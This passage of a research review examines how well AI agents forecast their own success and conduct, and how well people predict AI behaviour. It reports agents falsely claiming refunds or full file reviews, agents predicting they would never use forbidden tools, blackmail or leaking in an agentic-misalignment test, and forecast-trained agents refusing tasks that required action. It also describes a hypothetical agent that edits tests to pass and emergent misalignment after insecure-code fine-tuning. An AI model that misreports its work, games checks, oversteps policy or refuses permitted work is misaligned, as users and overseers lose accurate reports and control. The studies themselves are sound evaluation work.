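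Looking for bugs produced the best calibration of the three methods for every model. As in the worked example, GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so they became more realistic on average without separating the two groups. Fitting a curve that converts the ordinary reviews into observed success rates reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found some real faults, but again the difference was not significant.

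Kaddour and colleagues combined the forecast made before the run with the ordinary review by taking the higher of the two. This gave GPT and Claude their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but their worst calibration.

### Forecasts during a run

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, while its true success rate was 27%. Its calibration error at the halfway point was 0.19, lower than with any of the methods in the table, but its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 because its forecasts had fallen for nearly every run, including those that went on to succeed. Only Gemini got better at distinguishing successful runs from failures later in the run, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

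Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in earlier Claude models. They had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and forecast their success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also had the working agent judge its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

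The Sonnet models' ability to rank tasks by their chance of success improved at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the rest.

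A good AUROC for forecasts made during a run can also be misleading. In some environments, runs that are still going after many steps usually fail, so an agent could score well by lowering its confidence at every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output, and it reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 in three environments.

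Hathidara therefore distinguishes an agent's ability to predict which tasks it will fail from its ability to predict which attempts at a given task will fail. The test for the second ability compares successful and failed attempts at the same task at the same step, so the agent's predictions can't rely on the task's difficulty or the length of the run. The distinction matters most for agents with low outcome consistency, which may be able to estimate their odds on a task but not predict how the current run will end.

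Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step, with a reward based on the Brier score against the final result. In the household game ALFWorld, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its ranking in the first few steps improved modestly. Its task success did not fall. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was still much worse at telling good attempts at a task from bad ones.

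### Claims of success after a run

Most agents in everyday use report that the work is done and never state a probability. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench, and 1,730 of them failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed in its last message that it had taken an action, such as issuing a refund, when it had not. In another 44%, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed over to a person, and the rest were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, and the results agreed with human judgement on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

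The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to conclude in its chains of thought that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45–48% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but acknowledges that one such domain isn't enough to establish this.

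A false claim of success doesn't always mean that the agent misjudged its chances. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not look at every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The agent didn't need to forecast anything to report this correctly, because its own record of tool calls showed which files it had opened.

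The usefulness of a success claim also depends on how often the agent makes one when it has succeeded. If an agent always claims success, its claims don't help predict whether it succeeded. This was nearly the case for four of the six agents that read pages as text in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which altered web tasks to make them harder. These four declared the task complete in 99–100% of runs on the altered tasks, although 54–85% of the runs failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an online purchase, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order.

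Agents that control robots did much better in *CodeActionBench* (2026). Three agents claimed success on 88–98% of their successful attempts and 15–34% of their failed ones. As binary forecasts, these claims have AUROCs of about 0.81 to 0.92. The agents probably did better because they could see the result in camera images, whereas a coding agent usually can't see the tests its patch must pass.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis et al., 2026) measured how well agents anticipate their results on tests they can't see. Fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, worked for hours on engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft. They could test their work on example cases, but their scores came from hidden ones. Each model then read the log of its run and forecast its score on a scale from 0 to 100. All fourteen were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. They expected to do 5.5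 points worse on the hidden cases than on the examples, but did 18 points worse. In half the runs, the agent had noted that its solution might not work on new cases, yet those forecasts were just as overoptimistic as the rest.

Part of this overconfidence may come from how the benchmark was built. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that a leading agent already did well on, which favours tasks that are harder than they look. Anyone judging these tasks by appearance would be too optimistic, so the agents may be less overconfident about ordinary work.

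The models were better at comparing their own attempts. Each model made eight attempts at every task, and submitting the one with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement over a random pick that always submitting the best attempt would have. The agents made these forecasts after the run, when they could review everything they had done, and they predicted scores instead of success or failure. Even so, the results show that an agent can be far too optimistic about all its attempts but still have some idea which is best.

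## Can a model forecast its own conduct?

Users can correctly forecast that an agent will succeed without knowing what it will do along the way. The agent may finish the job but also delete a file or lie to a customer. Developers may have little choice but to ask the model how it would behave in situations that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to stage.

To test a model's forecasts of its own conduct, researchers measure how often it does something in a range of situations, ask it in a separate conversation how often it would, and compare the two. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a large comparison of this kind in *Strangers to Themselves*. In one of their tests, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and a user then insists that a different option is right. The model must forecast how often it gives up its correct answer in each subject, such as law or biology. Llama 3.3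 70B forecast 0% for every subject, but its true rate varied by subject.

The main score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. A forecaster that gives the same figure every time also gets 0. Correlation does not measure whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, so a model that forecast 1%, 2% and 3% for situations with true rates of 20%, 40% and 60% would still score 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report how far the forecasts are above or below the true rates on average.

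### Why a correct forecast doesn't prove self-knowledge

Suppose every AI assistant backs down more often on questions about law than on arithmetic. A model that has learned this from its training text can forecast its own pattern quite well, but it would make the same forecast for any other assistant. To show self-knowledge, a model has to predict its own behavior better than an outsider with the same information could.

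In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to single prompts, such as the second word. They compared each model with a different one that had learned from examples of the first model's behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that others can't get by observing it. But the other models had only a limited number of examples to learn from, and better-informed ones might have predicted just as well.

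Blandfort and Pawar therefore compare a model's forecasts with several alternatives.

| Alternative forecast | What follows if it is as good as the model's own |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" | The answer doesn't depend on whom the question is about |
| The average of what other models forecast about themselves | Models' answers about themselves are interchangeable |
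| The answer of an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) with the same record of the model's conduct | The useful information is in the record |
| The average measured conduct of other models | Models largely share the conduct |

They also estimated a noise ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations, nine because the model never showed the conduct and six because the measurements were too noisy.

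### Nine evaluations

Five of the evaluations score single answers. They measure whether a model treats people differently based on demographic group, answers exam questions correctly, gives up correct answers under pressure, chooses an option it believes is wrong because it earns more points on the exam, or asserts something it doesn't believe when its instructions push it to.

The other four concern agents. PropensityBench tests whether an agent resorts to a forbidden tool as pressure on it increases. Two evaluations use τ²-bench's airline tasks and count how often the agent makes a change that company policy forbids, and how often it transfers the customer to a person. The agentic misalignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could protect its goals or itself by blackmailing someone, leaking documents or letting a person die.

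The twelve model entries are six small and medium-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that are each entered twice, with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen forecasting methods, and the table gives the correlations for eight of them. The last two columns are simple averages of the published figures for each evaluation.

| Source of the forecast | All nine | Five on single answers | Four on agents |
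|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Model, with a record of its own conduct | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Outside analyst with the same record | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Model, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Same question about AI agents in general, with the items | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
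| Other models' answers about themselves, with the items | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

(The two rows that use a record leave out agentic misalignment.)

A model that knows only the situation can hardly forecast its own conduct. Seeing the exact items helps, but then asking about AI agents in general predicts the model's conduct just as well as asking about the model itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error. A record of past conduct also helps, but the outside analyst used it better than the model did. When the small models all read one another's records, they forecast their own conduct no better than the others' (0.24 against 0.25).

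The 0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging many forecasts, which removes much of the error in any single one. A fairer test compares one model's answers with its own conduct and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, a difference of 0.02.

When asked about AI agents in general, a model may answer by predicting its own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar found some support for this in their development data. When they showed models exam questions and asked how another, named model would do, the answers fitted the answering model's own conduct (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading an item apparently triggers some of the same processing regardless of which model the question is about. This weakens the comparison with the general question, but it doesn't explain why a model's answers fit other models' conduct almost as well as its own.

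Other models' measured conduct was the best predictor of all. It isn't a substitute for asking, since somebody has to run the test on those other models first. Its main use is to show how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between a model's conduct and the average conduct of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, then the share of the measurable variation that is specific to the model is

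1 − (r / c)²

For example, the share is 0.56 when r = 0.6 and c = 0.9. It was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for the exam with misleading points, because models find the same subjects hard and are misled in the same places. A model's forecast of its own conduct can therefore add almost nothing on either exam. For forbidden changes by the airline agent, the share was about 0.97. These figures are upper limits, since a model may be unable to report some of the stable variation.

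After accounting for other models' conduct, a model's forecast from a description added no detectable information about its own conduct. Its forecast from the exact items still had a small correlation with the remaining variation (0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but the model could also have read the items well in a way the other models happened to miss.

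### What the agent evaluations can show

The evaluations where models differed most, and where self-knowledge would have helped most, mainly involved agents. But in those evaluations the model saw only the opening state of a run and had to imagine how a customer would keep pushing or how the pressure would mount. A poor forecast may therefore reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction. The correlations are also rough because each τ²-bench evaluation had only seven situations and PropensityBench had only ten.

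Agentic misalignment is an exception because the opening state contained the full instructions and every email. Models still predicted a rate of 0% almost every time, but measured rates reached 85% in the scenario where someone could die.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried forecasting a model's behaviour by observing it instead of asking it. GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from a description of the situation, and the rate at which the model misbehaved in them served as the forecast. This was the most expensive method and did poorly overall (0.14), but it was the best for agentic misalignment (0.56). Giving GPT-5.5 the original scenarios as well lowered that figure to 0.27. It then copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to the harmful choice, so a test can look realistic and still miss the behaviour it is meant to bring out.

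### Flattering answers

Models mostly predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is plainly bad, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. They also predicted slightly higher exam accuracy for themselves, so they weren't simply giving themselves lower numbers.

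The wording of the question explains part of this. Models often take "would you" as asking for their policy and reply that they would not, but take the question about AI agents in general as asking for an estimate. In 27% of paired answers to the same item, a model forecast exactly 0% for itself and something higher for AI agents in general. The reverse happened in 3%.

Describing the test in more detail can make a model's forecast less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. Its forecast fell to 0% when the question included an explanation that this meant picking a wrong answer for points. On PropensityBench, every model forecast that it would never use the forbidden tool. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour worked better there, probably because the model could answer without giving a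 rate for its own misconduct.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking a model about AI agents in general rather than about itself, since this removes much of the bias. Without the items, the average understatement fell from 19 points to 7. But the typical error didn't shrink. It was 25 points for questions about the model itself and 27 for the general ones. On the exam with misleading points, models' forecasts for themselves were almost right on average, whereas their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. The general question is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance, but it isn't more accurate.

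These figures also leave out the models that never misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench test set, so their forecast of 0% was correct. A correlation can't be computed from constant values, so Blandfort and Pawar had to drop these cases. The average understatement therefore describes only models that sometimes misbehave. Both kinds of model give the same answer, so a developer can't tell from the forecast which kind they have.

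### Do more capable models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared small and frontier models on the four text-based evaluations where the frontier models' conduct still varied enough. When models forecast their conduct from a description, the correlation between forecast and conduct was only 0.02 higher for frontier models (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). When they were given the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones. The frontier models' forecasts fitted smaller models' conduct about as well as their own. Reasoning improved models' forecasts about AI agents in general as well as about themselves.

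The plan was to claim that scale makes no meaningful difference if the interval was narrow enough, but it was too wide. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to forecast themselves better from a description (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models this could easily be chance. With only three frontier models, the comparison can't establish whether self-knowledge improves with capability.

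*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did find the best results in the most capable models, but on a different task. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. This task tests whether a model can report its present internal state, and a model could do that well yet be unable to predict how often it would break a rule next week.

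### Training a model on its own record

If models don't learn about their own conduct in ordinary training, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar measured how four models answered questions about many kinds of behaviour and trained each model on the results. The target was how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This tendency differs a lot between models.

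All four became much better at predicting this, but the training also changed how they answered. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts matched its old behaviour (a correlation of 0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). A second round of training, on the new behaviour, would shift its answers again, so its forecasts would be accurate only once further training stopped changing how it answers. Gemma-4-31B, which changed little, came close to that point after one round. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama 3.3 70B also partly described its old behaviour, but in their figures its forecasts correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74).

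Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On the evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its own conduct rose by 0.41 after training. The correlation between other models' average conduct and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. Only the remaining 0.29 could be a gain in self-knowledge, and that gain didn't extend to most other evaluations.

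Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used and confirmed that it works for single prompts. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common answer. Its forecasts of how it behaves across situations barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about its coming answer, and training only has to connect that information to the forecast. A rate over many situations isn't present in any single calculation, so the model would have to memorise it. They didn't look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

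### Questions about a single prompt

Other experiments use single prompts. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models nine kinds of questions about their own answers, such as whether a given change to the prompt would alter the answer, how often a feature would appear in it, or which part of the prompt mattered most.

The models made some simple mistakes in predicting their own answers. Adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both had said their answer would stay the same. Another word problem ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 named this instruction as the part with the most influence on its answer, but it had ignored the instruction in all five samples.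 Removing the request to give the result in hours changed its answer every time.

Zeng and colleagues score each model by how far it beats a simple rule based only on the model's overall tendencies. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so even perfect self-prediction would score only 0.05. No model could reach the maximum score of 1 on these tasks, although Zeng and colleagues describe the best average, 0.147 for DeepSeek-V3.1, as far from it. A model whose answers rarely change has less room to score well, which may be one reason why some smaller models beat stronger ones at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change their answers.

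Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the average score of three open models. The researchers usually calculated the correct answers once, from the model's behaviour before training, and found no significant difference when they recalculated them during training. The shift in behaviour that complicated Blandfort and Pawar's experiment apparently mattered less here.

Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict each other. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but in another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in predicting itself on one task. A stronger model may be better at predicting any model's behaviour, which can hide a small self-prediction advantage or be mistaken for one.

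Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. On average across their tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In some tasks, a model had to predict, without writing out any reasoning, one of the first ten words of its answer, or which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. In others, it had to guess which version of a question had produced an answer, or recover a secret word from clues.

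However, the other models in this comparison had no record of the target's behaviour. A model may beat them simply because it processes the prompt the same way when predicting its answer as when giving it. This doesn't show that an outsider with a good record would do worse. The advantage also concerns individual answers, as in Binder and colleagues' work, so a model could have it without knowing how often it misbehaves across many situations.

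The dilemmas come closest to a forecast of a longer process. GPT-5.2's predictions of its choice after reasoning were closer to its actual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to where its reasoning will lead. A simpler explanation may be that the request for a prediction made the model less confident. This would improve its score even if it had no idea what it would decide, because they measured the difference with the KL divergence, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

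### Forecasting the next few actions

None of these single-prompt tests involves an agent acting over several steps. Zeng and colleagues did train models partly on recorded conversations with simulated tools, asking them to predict how an edit would change the rest of the interaction. This training improved two of three models on the single-prompt questions and made the third worse, but the researchers didn't report testing how well agents forecast their own actions.

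In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents to forecast their own actions. For each step of a successful run, the model learns to write out the action it took and the K actions that followed, given only the history up to that step. The same model also learns to act through ordinary reinforcement learning. In use, it chooses one action at a time and makes no forecasts.

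The forecasts are meant to make agents more successful, and they mostly did. Success rose from 64.5% to 72.5% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, and from 41.7% to 55.4% on the standard tasks of AppWorld. Forecasting two actions ahead worked best. Forecasting four ahead did slightly worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the agent not yet being able to see the observations in between. They don't report how often the forecasts were right.

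Those forecasts would also be biased as predictions of conduct, because the model learns only from successful runs. Suppose an agent chooses route A in half its runs and succeeds in 80% of them, and chooses route B in the other half and succeeds in 20%. Route A then accounts for 80% of the successful runs, so the model learns to forecast A with 80% probability, although it takes that route only half the time. In general, the probability it learns for a sequence of actions is proportional to

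P(the agent takes these actions) × P(success, given these actions)

Forecast training that uses only successful runs can distort an agent's behaviour, as it did on the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The right response in 38% of these tasks is to refuse the customer's request, which is easy because the agent doesn't have to do anything, so most successful runs early in training were refusals. The model learned to expect refusals and began refusing in tasks that required action. Its success rate ended at 16.2%, compared with 26.2% for an agent without forecast training. Including failed runs would represent the agent's behaviour more accurately, but when Yu and colleagues tried this, the agents learned to imitate their failures and soon stopped earning any reward. A developer who wants forecasts that reflect failures as well as successes would probably have to train a separate forecaster.

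A fair test of an agent's plan would collect the forecast in a separate copy of the conversation, because an agent that can see its own forecast may follow it as an instruction. That could help someone who wants the agent to commit to a plan, but it wouldn't show that the agent can predict what it would otherwise have done.

The test would also need repeated runs from the same state, because an agent whose next action varies can at best forecast the probability of each action. The score should therefore compare those probabilities with how often each action occurs. Measuring how well one set of runs predicts another would give an estimate of the noise ceiling.

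An agent's later actions depend on what its tools return, so it should be able to make conditional forecasts, such as that it will edit the test if its second fix fails. Researchers could score such a forecast on the runs where the condition is met. They would also have to ignore harmless differences, such as the order in which the agent reads two files.

The controls would be the same as for rates of misconduct. Another model would forecast from the same state, with and without a record of the agent's earlier runs, and comparing the agent's next steps with other agents' would show how much of its behavior any competent agent would share. The test should also include a naive guess, because in a game like ALFWorld a forecaster who always says "go to" will often name the right type of action. Yu and colleagues' training already runs each task several times and records what the agent did at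 every step, so it produces much of the data this test needs.

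## How well do people predict what AI systems will do?

Models' forecasts of their own success and conduct are often too optimistic, so it matters how well their users can predict these things themselves. A manager who gives work to an agent may want to know whether it will succeed, which of several options it will choose, or what it will do next. Researchers have tested people on the first two, but mostly with simpler systems, such as a program that plays a video game or a chatbot that answers one question.

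### Whether a system will succeed

An early experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 students play 30 rounds and then watch 40 recorded landings. A human flew half of them, and a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error flew the rest. Each recording stopped 50–75% of the way through, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback between guesses.

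The table shows how often the students were right when they knew who was flying. The last row is calculated from the other two, since 60% of the landings succeeded.

| Landings | Flown by the AI | Flown by the human |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.2% |

Always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students were about the AI, and is a stricter baseline than the coin toss Kandul and colleagues use. The students' guesses were somewhat informative, with an AUROC of about 0.58 for the AI and 0.68 for the human. But they were not informative enough to act on, because when students guessed that the AI would fail, it still landed safely about half the time.

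Accuracy was similar among other students who didn't know who was flying, at about 58% for the AI and 66% for the human, so the gap came from how the two flew and not from beliefs about AI. The neural network tended to fly outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the middle, whereas people usually steadied the ship above the middle and then descended. Kandul and colleagues think this unfamiliar strategy made the AI harder to predict. That is plausible, but the experiment used only one neural network, so it can't show that AI systems are generally harder to predict than people.

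The students didn't notice the gap and thought they had predicted both pilots equally well. Those who played better were no better at predicting, but they were more confident in their predictions.

People also have to guess from a few answers what else a language model can do. Such guesses work well when made about humans, since someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly multiply two numbers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024 that show how they fail for language models. Vafa and colleagues found that people were good at predicting a human's performance on one task from performance on another, but poor at predicting a language model's. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect language models to struggle with the things humans find difficult.

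Errors like the Qwen model's are hard to predict. The model mostly failed one mathematics problem when the problem mentioned exactly one cup of water. A teacher who saw a student solve the problem with two cups would have no reason to expect trouble with one.

### Which option it will choose

Many decisions have no right answer, so knowing how capable a system is doesn't help predict them. In a study by He and colleagues, 300 Americans made nine decisions about money, such as how much to bet or give to a stranger. They then forecast the average choice of an AI chatbot that had to decide for a human user. They saw the chatbot's instructions and earned ten cents for each forecast within 10% of the true average. The chatbot, GPT-4o, answered without writing out any reasoning, so the forecasts were about single answers, not agent runs.

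| Decision | People's average choice | Their average forecast for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

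In all nine decisions, the average forecast was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. They measure it by

r = |forecast − people's choice| / (|forecast − people's choice| + |forecast − GPT-4o's choice|)

where all three values are averages. A value of 1 means that the forecast matches GPT-4o, and 0 means that it matches people's own choices. For tokens given away out of 100, r is 0.20, the highest of the nine values. The lowest is 0.08.

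The formula ignores the direction of the error, which makes one forecast look better than it was. GPT-4o bet fewer of the 100 tokens than people did, but people expected it to bet more. The formula gives this forecast r = 0.15, although people's own bets were closer to GPT-4o's actual bets than the forecast was.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than average, out of 100, expected GPT-4o to give away about 3.5 more than other participants expected. GPT-4o's average choice doesn't depend on who forecasts it, so these differences can only add error.

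Participants had made their own choices before forecasting, so they might simply have repeated the numbers they remembered. To test this, He and colleagues also asked them to forecast how many of 200 tokens GPT-4o would give away, a decision the participants had not faced. Generous people still expected more generosity from GPT-4o, while their bets barely predicted this forecast. This rules out simple copying, though making the earlier choices may still have drawn people's attention to their own preferences.

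He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to forecast what humans would choose. These forecasters projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their average forecasts were far more accurate. For example, their average forecast of how many of 100 tokens a person would give away was off by 4 tokens, compared with 17 for forecasts of GPT-4o. He and colleagues suggest that people may be better at predicting other people than at predicting AI.

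However, averages can't establish that people can be easier to predict. If everyone forecast that others would choose as they did, the average forecast would equal the average choice, even if nobody knew anything about anyone else. The Lunar Lander experiment is better evidence because it scored each guess separately.

### How projection affects delegation

People who expect an AI to share their preferences will let it decide too often. He et al. show with a mathematical model that, as a result, improving the AI can leave its user worse off.

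Suppose a user's loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the ideal one. Users who decide for themselves, without looking into the details, lose 1 on average. The AI's decisions are off by b, so users who delegate to it lose b². But if they recognise only a share r of this deviation, they expect to lose only r²b².

Suppose r is 0.2, as in the decision about how many of 100 tokens to give away. If b is 6, users expect to lose 0.04 × 36 = 1.44 by delegating, so they decide for themselves and lose 1. If developers then reduce b to 3, users expect to lose only 0.36, so they start delegating and actually lose 9. Real users who noticed such losses would probably stop delegating, but users in the model never learn from their results.

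### When people can work out the rule

Participants in both experiments forecast without learning whether they were right. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 1,250 participants to one of 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Participants saw a ranked feed, practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each question whether they were right. They then predicted the order of new pairs without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

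Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions: its underlying concept comes readily to mind, the concept is a single idea, and people understand the concept the same way the algorithm applies it. Prediction accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others. Accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable algorithm that met the conditions, compared with 61.6% for the most predictable of the others.

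An algorithm's complexity mattered much less. People could predict a ranking based on GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality, although nobody can follow the calculations inside GPT-4o. They did little better than chance when the algorithm simply counted words such as "I" and "my", because few thought to look for that.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the third condition, which requires that a person who applies the concept gets the same result as the algorithm. Meeting this condition is almost the same as predicting the algorithm correctly. Popowski and colleagues also broke the condition for some algorithms by adding random noise to the ranking, which lowers the noise ceiling.

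Participants who described the rule fully and correctly made the right prediction 97.5% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the rule rather than applying it. Some did well with a wrong rule. For example, many thought that an algorithm based only on likes also counted replies or reposts, which worked because popular posts tend to have many of all three. Someone using that rule would start to fail on posts with many replies and few likes, and might not know why.

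The imaginary coding agent that edits a test whenever a bug is hard to fix would fail the first condition, because people might not think of its rule in advance. Popowski and colleagues tested fixed rules on one kind of post, and an agent's behavior over many steps may not follow such a simple rule.

### Expecting good behaviour

People who configure a chatbot have to predict how it will behave across many conversations. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 Americans wrote system prompts (standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional-support chatbot. Before talking to the chatbot, they rated how strongly they expected it to show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter people and agree with them).

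Participants could partly predict which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their forecasts were positively correlated with the measured values for all fifteen traits that could be analysed, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But they overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias.

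The measured values didn't come from the chatbots' conversations. Karny and colleagues recorded the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it responded under instructions to show a trait or its opposite. The difference between the two averages gives a direction b in the space of possible activity. If a is the activity at the end of a participant's system prompt, the trait score is

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

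which measures how far a extends in that direction. Karny and colleagues checked the scores on prompts written to express each trait at one of five levels. The intended level accounted for 73–90% of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (making up facts).

The evidence that people can rank prompts is stronger than the evidence that they are too optimistic. Claiming that people overestimate honesty requires assuming that a rating of 7 out of 10 is equivalent to a certain level of internal activity, whereas a correlation doesn't require this assumption. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made the forecasts look more extreme than participants intended. Some errors also count twice, because honesty and sycophancy were opposite ends of one scale. Not all the errors were too optimistic,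 since participants slightly underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be.

The models in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments also predicted that they would behave better than they did when measured. If users really are too optimistic, asking a model how it will behave will often reinforce their optimism instead of correcting it.

### A result that experts did not expect

Experts can also be surprised, especially by how new training changes a model. In the best-known example, called emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving malicious advice or praising Nazis. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this.

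Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the discovery, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he and his colleagues asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had it. He knows of no theory that had predicted it. A full forecast would have had to include many details. The effect disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. On this dataset it was much weaker in less capable models, and even GPT-4o misbehaved in only some of its answers.

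The survey is good evidence that the result surprised experts, but it can't show how well they forecast in general. Researchers have more reason to survey their colleagues about a result that looks surprising, so such surveys will tend to cover results that experts predict badly. A single event is also weak evidence about calibration. If well-calibrated experts give each of twenty strange results a 5% chance, one should happen on average. In a fair test, experts would give probabilities for a set of planned experiments before anyone knew the results.

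*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* later offered an explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour fits the training examples better and is more stable when the model is slightly disturbed. This explanation will help people predict future surprises only if it also works well for untested training data.

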